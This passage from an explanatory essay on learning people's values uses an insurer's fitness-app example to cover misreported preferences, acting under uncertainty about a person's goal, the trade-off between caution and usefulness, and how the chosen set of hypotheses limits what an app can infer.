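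A more serious objection from another commenter is that, in most of the cases they had seen, people who made obviously false claims about their values sincerely believed what they said and had overlooked their own contrary behaviour. Such people would show no signs of lying, so the detector would pass the gym member's claim that training comes first, and an app that relied on the detector would give that claim more weight. Armstrong's method could therefore help correct misreporting but make denial harder to notice.

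### Acting while still unsure

A system that can't determine a person's goal may still be able to avoid harming them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies Ramachandran and Amir's rule of acting on the average reward to a robot that can learn nothing more about the person's goal. If the robot can still ask or wait, it should also consider the value of doing so.

Suppose the insurer's customer is going on holiday, where nobody will record their evenings. An app can book them a hotel with either a gym or a bar. The right hotel is worth 1 to the customer and the wrong one 0. The app can also let the customer choose, which is worth 0.9 because choosing takes some effort. The app should therefore book the gym hotel only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that the customer wants to train.

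After three gym visits, an app that ignored the premium would put the probability that the customer wants to train at 99.8 per cent and book the gym hotel, whereas one that accounted for the premium would put it at only 51 per cent and leave the choice to the customer. Suppose instead that an app has no data on whether anyone is watching. It starts with a 10 per cent probability that the customer faces a penalty of 3 for being seen at the bar, and treats training and drinking as equally likely goals. After three gym visits, it puts the probability that the customer wants to train at 88 per cent, so it leaves the choice to them. After 30 visits in a row, that probability is only 67 per cent, because an unwatched customer who wanted to train would probably have missed a few. Even a small initial probability of concealment can therefore prevent overconfidence.

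A cautious app leaves customers who really want to train to choose a hotel themselves, even though it could have chosen one for them. A system that kept handing back decisions would be of little use, especially to people who had asked for help with a habit. Caution makes most sense when a wrong decision would do much more harm than a delay, or would be hard to reverse.

Keeping several hypotheses also helps only if the true one is among them. Suppose the customer doesn't care about training or drinking and goes to the gym because a friend works there. If the app's hypotheses cover only trainers and drinkers, with or without an audience, more gym visits will never identify the friend as the reason. The app may confidently book a hotel with a gym, even though the friend won't be there.

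A longer list would make this less likely, but it can't include every explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem implies that an app that treated every possible explanation as equally plausible would learn nothing from watching the customer. Someone has to decide which explanations to include and how to weight them. If they leave out the possibility that people are hiding something, the app can't infer it, however much data it has.
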